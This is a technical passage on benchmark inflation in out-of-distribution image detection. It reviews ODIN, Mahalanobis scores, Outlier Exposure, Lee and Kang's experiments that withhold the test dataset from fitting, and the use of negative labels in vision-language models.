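When ODIN's temperature T is large, doubling it halves the amount by which each image's highest softmax probability exceeds 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and leaves the ranking of images unchanged. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* also reports that ODIN is insensitive to T once it is large enough. Tuning ODIN then mostly means choosing ε, the size of the input perturbation, and a single number can't describe a dataset in much detail.

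The full Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) has more to fit. It computes a Mahalanobis score Mₗ(x) at several layers l and adds them up:

s(x) = Σₗ aₗ Mₗ(x)

The weights aₗ come from a regression on ID and OOD images, so each OOD dataset has its own set. SVHN differs strongly from CIFAR-10 in early layers, whereas held-out CIFAR-10 classes differ from the training classes only in later ones. A regression on SVHN could therefore put most of the weight on early layers and produce a detector that misses images of an unfamiliar animal.

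Outlier Exposure uses OOD images to train the classifier itself. The usual loss for an ID image x of class y is −log p_y(x). For each auxiliary image x′, Outlier Exposure adds

−(λ/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

where λ sets the importance of the auxiliary images. This term is smallest when every class gets a probability of 1/K. With two classes and λ = 1, an even split costs 0.69 and a 90–10 split costs 1.20, so training pushes the classifier towards even splits on unfamiliar images.

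Outlier Exposure is less prone to this problem than a score fitted on the test dataset, because its auxiliary images normally come from a different dataset than the test images. But this helps only to the extent that the datasets differ, and the difference was small for Tiny ImageNet and the ImageNet outliers.

Developers who fit a score on the test dataset usually split that dataset, fitting on one part and testing on the other. This stops the detector from succeeding by memorising individual images, but the detector can still succeed by recognising the dataset, because both parts come from the same source.

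### Testing on a third dataset

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) addressed this with three datasets. The first supplies the ID images, the second the OOD images for fitting, and the third different OOD images for the test. They averaged over 308 such combinations of common datasets and noise, and compared the results with 46 ordinary two-dataset tests.

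The clearest case was a plain binary classifier trained to tell the first dataset from the second. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on the third, where guessing gives 50%. In general, two-dataset tests most overstated the accuracy of the methods with the most freedom in fitting. ODIN, which has only a few constants to set, did best on the larger and more complex images, although its average accuracy was still below 80%.

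Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the score, and Shafaei and colleagues chose the threshold on the second dataset too. Part of the fall may therefore come from a badly placed threshold rather than a score that ranks images badly. Comparing AUROC avoids this problem.

### Withholding the test dataset from the fit

Lee and Kang compared AUROC with and without the test dataset in the fit. Their procedure for each OOD dataset t is as follows:

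1. Split the ID validation images into halves A and B. Split every OOD dataset into two halves as well.
2. Fit a score on A and the first half of t. Its AUROC on B and the second half of t is w(t), the figure that the usual protocol would report.
3. Fit the same kind of score on A and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets. Its AUROC on B and the second half of t is h(t).

The inflation is the average difference over the n OOD datasets:

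I = (1/n) Σₜ (w(t) − h(t))

Both scores face the same test images and use the same ID images for fitting. Only the OOD images used for fitting change.

Lee and Kang applied this to 11 public ImageNet-1K classifiers and to six CIFAR-100 architectures, each trained three times. They used the OOD datasets from OpenOOD v1.5, five for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100.

They also needed a baseline with nothing to fit. Let dₖ(x) be the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's features, scaled to length 1, to the mean of class k. Their baseline, VarRatio, is

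s(x) = log Varₖ dₖ(x) − log minₖ dₖ(x)

An ID image should be close to one class and much further from the rest, which gives a small minimum distance and a large variance between distances. Multiplying all the distances by a constant adds the same number to every score, so the ranking stays the same.

They then fitted three increasingly flexible scores. The simplest, α Varₖ dₖ(x) − minₖ dₖ(x), has one adjustable constant, α. The next combines 13 summary scores, such as the nearest distance, the energy and the gap between the top two logits. The last uses the whole feature vector. The table shows AUROC averaged over classifiers and OOD datasets.

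| Fitted score | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, withheld | Inflation | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, withheld | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 0 | 80.84% | 80.84% | 0 |
| One constant | 89.91% | 89.39% | 0.52 | 82.28% | 80.75% | 1.53 |
| 13 summary scores, linear | 92.09% | 90.15% | 1.94 | 85.23% | 80.42% | 4.80 |
| 13 summary scores, neural network | 93.37% | 89.84% | 3.53 | 87.62% | 79.77% | 7.85 |
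| All features, linear | 98.91% | 91.65% | 7.26 | 94.51% | 74.70% | 19.82 |
| All features, neural network | 99.08% | 91.41% | 7.68 | 94.21% | 74.54% | 19.67 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear rule on all features appears to beat the unfitted baseline by almost 14 points. With the test dataset withheld, it is 6 points worse than the baseline, so relying on the reported figure would mean choosing the worse detector.

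The problem is less severe on ImageNet. The linear rule appears to beat VarRatio by 9.78 points, but the gain falls to 2.52 points when the test dataset is withheld from fitting. The rule still beat VarRatio for all 11 classifiers, so some of what it learned from other OOD datasets did transfer.

The differences are larger at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the linear rule's FPR@95 was 5.0% with the test dataset included and 35.3% without it, which is still better than VarRatio's 41.7%. On CIFAR-100, excluding the test dataset raised the linear rule's FPR@95 from 26.2% to 79.8%, which is worse than VarRatio's 72.7%.

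The fitted score's inputs made more difference than its number of parameters. Lee and Kang fitted networks of different sizes, from 13 parameters to about 540,000, to the same 13 summary scores. Between the smallest and the largest, inflation on ImageNet rose only from 1.94 to 3.55 points, and the AUROC on withheld datasets hardly moved, from 90.15% to 89.81%.

### Hiding which class an image resembles

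To find out what kind of input causes inflation, Lee and Kang fitted linear rules to two versions of each image's distances to all the classes. One version lists the distances in a fixed order, so that each position always refers to the same class. The other sorts them from smallest to largest, which hides the class each distance belongs to. Both versions also include the length of the rescaled feature vector.

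For example, suppose the classes are zebra, bus and banana. A striped cloth might have distances of 2, 9 and 9 from them, and a yellow cloth distances of 9, 9 and 2. With unsorted distances, a rule fitted on striped cloths can learn to reject images that lie near "zebra", which doesn't help it reject the yellow cloth. After sorting, both cloths have the distances 2, 9 and 9, so any rule treats them alike.

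| Input | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, withheld | Inflation | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, withheld | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted distances | 92.05% | 88.94% | 3.11 | 86.85% | 80.02% | 6.83 |
| Unsorted distances | 98.44% | 90.11% | 8.33 | 92.95% | 76.12% | 16.83 |

Unsorted distances produced more inflation for all 17 networks. Sorted and unsorted distances contain the same numbers, so this comparison is good evidence that a fit produces more inflation when it can respond to particular classes. It doesn't show that sorted distances make better detectors. On ImageNet, the unsorted version was still slightly ahead on withheld datasets, though that ordering changed with details of the fitting.

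An appendix gives inflation for individual datasets. In these tests, Lee and Kang reduced both inputs to 13 random combinations of the distances, so that each rule had only 13 numbers to fit.

| Input | Textures, ImageNet classifiers | Textures, CIFAR-100 classifiers | SVHN, CIFAR-100 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted distances | 3.59 | 3.20 | 5.75 |
| Unsorted distances | 16.67 | 17.07 | 20.01 |

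Of the five ImageNet test sets, Textures had the highest inflation with unsorted distances, perhaps because patterned surfaces tend to lie near a particular set of classes that other OOD datasets don't share. With a linear rule on all features, inflation was highest on SSB-hard, at 15.13 points, compared with 7.03 on Textures. Inflation was positive for every dataset, so no single one is responsible for the averages.

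Inflation shows that part of a score's success doesn't transfer, but it doesn't show exactly what the score learned. A rule fitted on SVHN might rely on the sharpness of Street View photographs or on the shapes of digits. Digits are a new class for a CIFAR-100 classifier, so a rule based on their shapes would capture something about novelty, but nothing general. Lee and Kang's "dataset identity" covers both kinds of rule. One way to separate them would be to fit a score on half the categories in Textures and test it on the other half, which would change the patterns but keep the source the same.

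### Length times angle

Lee and Kang derive a formula for the inflation when scores are linear. They assume that the ID images and each OOD dataset form clouds of the same shape in feature space, and rescale the space so that every cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The displacement Δₜ of dataset t is the vector from the centre of the ID cloud to the centre of t's cloud.

A linear score measures how far an image lies along some direction w. Along that direction, the distance between the two centres is

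d′ = (w · Δₜ) / ‖w‖

If the clouds are Gaussian, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A larger d′ therefore means better separation.

A rule fitted on t can point straight at it, with w = Δₜ. The separation is then the full length of the displacement, ‖Δₜ‖. A rule fitted on the other datasets points along their average displacement, Δ̄. If θ is the angle between Δ̄ and Δₜ, the separation is

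(Δ̄ · Δₜ) / ‖Δ̄‖ = ‖Δₜ‖ cos θ

Subtracting this from ‖Δₜ‖ gives the loss from withholding t:

‖Δₜ‖ (1 − cos θ)

In a two-dimensional example, the ID cloud is centred at (0, 0). Two OOD datasets of equal size, available for fitting, are centred at (2, 1) and (2, −1), so their average displacement from the ID centre is (2, 0). The test dataset is centred at (1.2, 1.6), at a distance of 2 from the ID centre.

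A rule fitted on the test dataset separates it from the ID images with d′ = 2, for an AUROC of 92.1%. A rule fitted on the other two datasets points along the horizontal axis, so it uses only the first coordinate and gets d′ = 1.2, for an AUROC of 80.2%. The formula gives the same loss in d′, 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8, since cos θ = 0.6. The AUROC is inflated by about 12 points, entirely because the test dataset differs from the ID images in the vertical direction, while the other two datasets, on average, do not.

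If the test dataset is twice as far away, at (2.4, 3.2), the loss in d′ doubles to 1.6, but AUROC falls only from 99.8% to 95.5%, so the inflation shrinks to about 4 points. AUROC can't exceed 100%, so it understates the loss when separation is already good. Lee and Kang saw this effect when they fitted linear rules to random directions of the ImageNet features. Inflation in AUROC peaked at 17.37 points with 128 directions and fell to 7.26 with all of them, while the loss in d′ kept growing.

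The formula also explains the effect of sorting. Sorted distances, like the 13 summary scores, don't identify which class is which, so different OOD datasets tend to look alike and their displacements point in similar directions. The average cosine was 0.91 for these inputs and 0.42 for inputs that identify the class. With 13 numbers to fit, the summary scores had a displacement of 1.61 and a cosine of 0.891, giving a predicted loss of about 0.18. Random directions of the features had a shorter displacement, 0.55, but a cosine of 0.403, giving a predicted loss of about 0.33.

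Across 274 combinations of ImageNet classifier and input, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973. Individual predictions were rougher, with average losses between three quarters and five thirds of the predicted value. With the formula, developers can skip the second round of fitting, but they still need sample images from dataset t, so they can't use it to predict how a detector will do on a source from which nobody has collected images.

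### One constant and the limits of the study

Tuning only the constant α, a common practice, caused almost no inflation. Lee and Kang chose α using the datasets that OpenOOD v1.5 designates for tuning (OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100), and measured inflation of −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. They conclude that choosing one number this way is sound.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. The datasets designated for tuning were also among the test sets, so the average includes results on datasets used to choose the constant. Tuning also offered little gain, as the tuned score beat VarRatio by 0.27 points on ImageNet and lost to it by 0.10 on CIFAR-100. The experiment supports tuning a single constant on a separate dataset, but not ODIN's practice of choosing new constants for every test.

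Lee and Kang fitted only linear rules and small neural networks, and used only two benchmarks. They did not measure the inflation for ODIN, for the layer weights of Lee, Lee and colleagues, or for Outlier Exposure, so applying their figures to those methods is extrapolation.

Inflation also depends on how many datasets are used to fit the score. With unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, it was 25.93 points when the score was fitted on one other dataset and 16.83 with all five. It was still falling at five, so a larger and more varied collection might reduce it further. The results may therefore not apply to Outlier Exposure, which can draw on many more kinds of image.

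Some of the withheld datasets were related to the remaining ones. Many of NINCO's photographs come from iNaturalist, which supplies another of the ImageNet test sets, and both MNIST and SVHN show digits. Withholding one member of such a pair leaves similar images in the data used for fitting, so images from a truly new source could be harder to detect than these results suggest. For CIFAR-100, Lee and Kang also used Tiny ImageNet without removing the known classes, so that set partly rewards detectors for rejecting known objects.

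### Giving a model the names of the test classes

Words can give away a test set as well as images can. NegLabel, the score that gives a vision-language model extra "negative" labels from outside the class list, provides an example. Let a(x, t) = exp(cos(x, t)/0.01), where cos(x, t) is the cosine similarity between the model's representations of image x and label t. With known class names t_c and negative labels u_m, the score is

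s(x) = Σ_c a(x, t_c) / (Σ_c a(x, t_c) + Σₘ a(x, u_m))

Suppose a photograph of a black-footed cat has a similarity of 0.30 to "lynx", a known class, and matches no other known class. Without negative labels, its score is 1. Adding the label "black-footed cat", with a similarity of 0.32, lowers the score to 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. The right negative label can therefore change the decision even when it matches the photograph only slightly better than the wrong class name does.

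Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several sources of negative labels on Fi-ImageNet-1K, their set of mislabelled ImageNet images. The table shows the average over eight vision-language models. EOE is an earlier method that gets likely outliers from a language model and uses a slightly different score.

| Negative labels | Number of labels | Mean FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| None, best of seven scores for each model | 0 | 77.8% |
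| General dictionary | 5,000 | 74.6% |
| Likely outliers from a language model (EOE) | 500 | 70.2% |
| Close relatives of each known class, from a language model | About 19,600 | 58.6% |
| The test set's own class names | 522 | 13.8% |

Giving the models the test set's own class names cut the error rate from 58.6% to 13.8%. Rozumnyi and colleagues present the lower figure as a bound on how far better labels could reduce the error, not as the performance of a usable detector. They conclude that the models can already distinguish most of these objects and that the main obstacle is finding the right words.

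The same figures show how much a detector can gain from information about the test set. The gain comes from knowing which unfamiliar objects to expect. Part of it may also come from leaving out thousands of irrelevant labels, some of which could match ID images and lower their scores. It can't come from recognising a different camera or website, because all the images come from ImageNet's own validation set.

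Even the realistic alternatives were tuned slightly to the test dataset, because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the dictionary size and the wording of the EOE prompt partly by how well they worked on Fi-ImageNet-1K. In Lee and Kang's experiments, tuning one constant on the test dataset itself improved FPR@95 by only 2 to 3.4 points over tuning it on the other datasets. If such choices have a similar effect on vision-language models, they account for very little of the 45-point gap.
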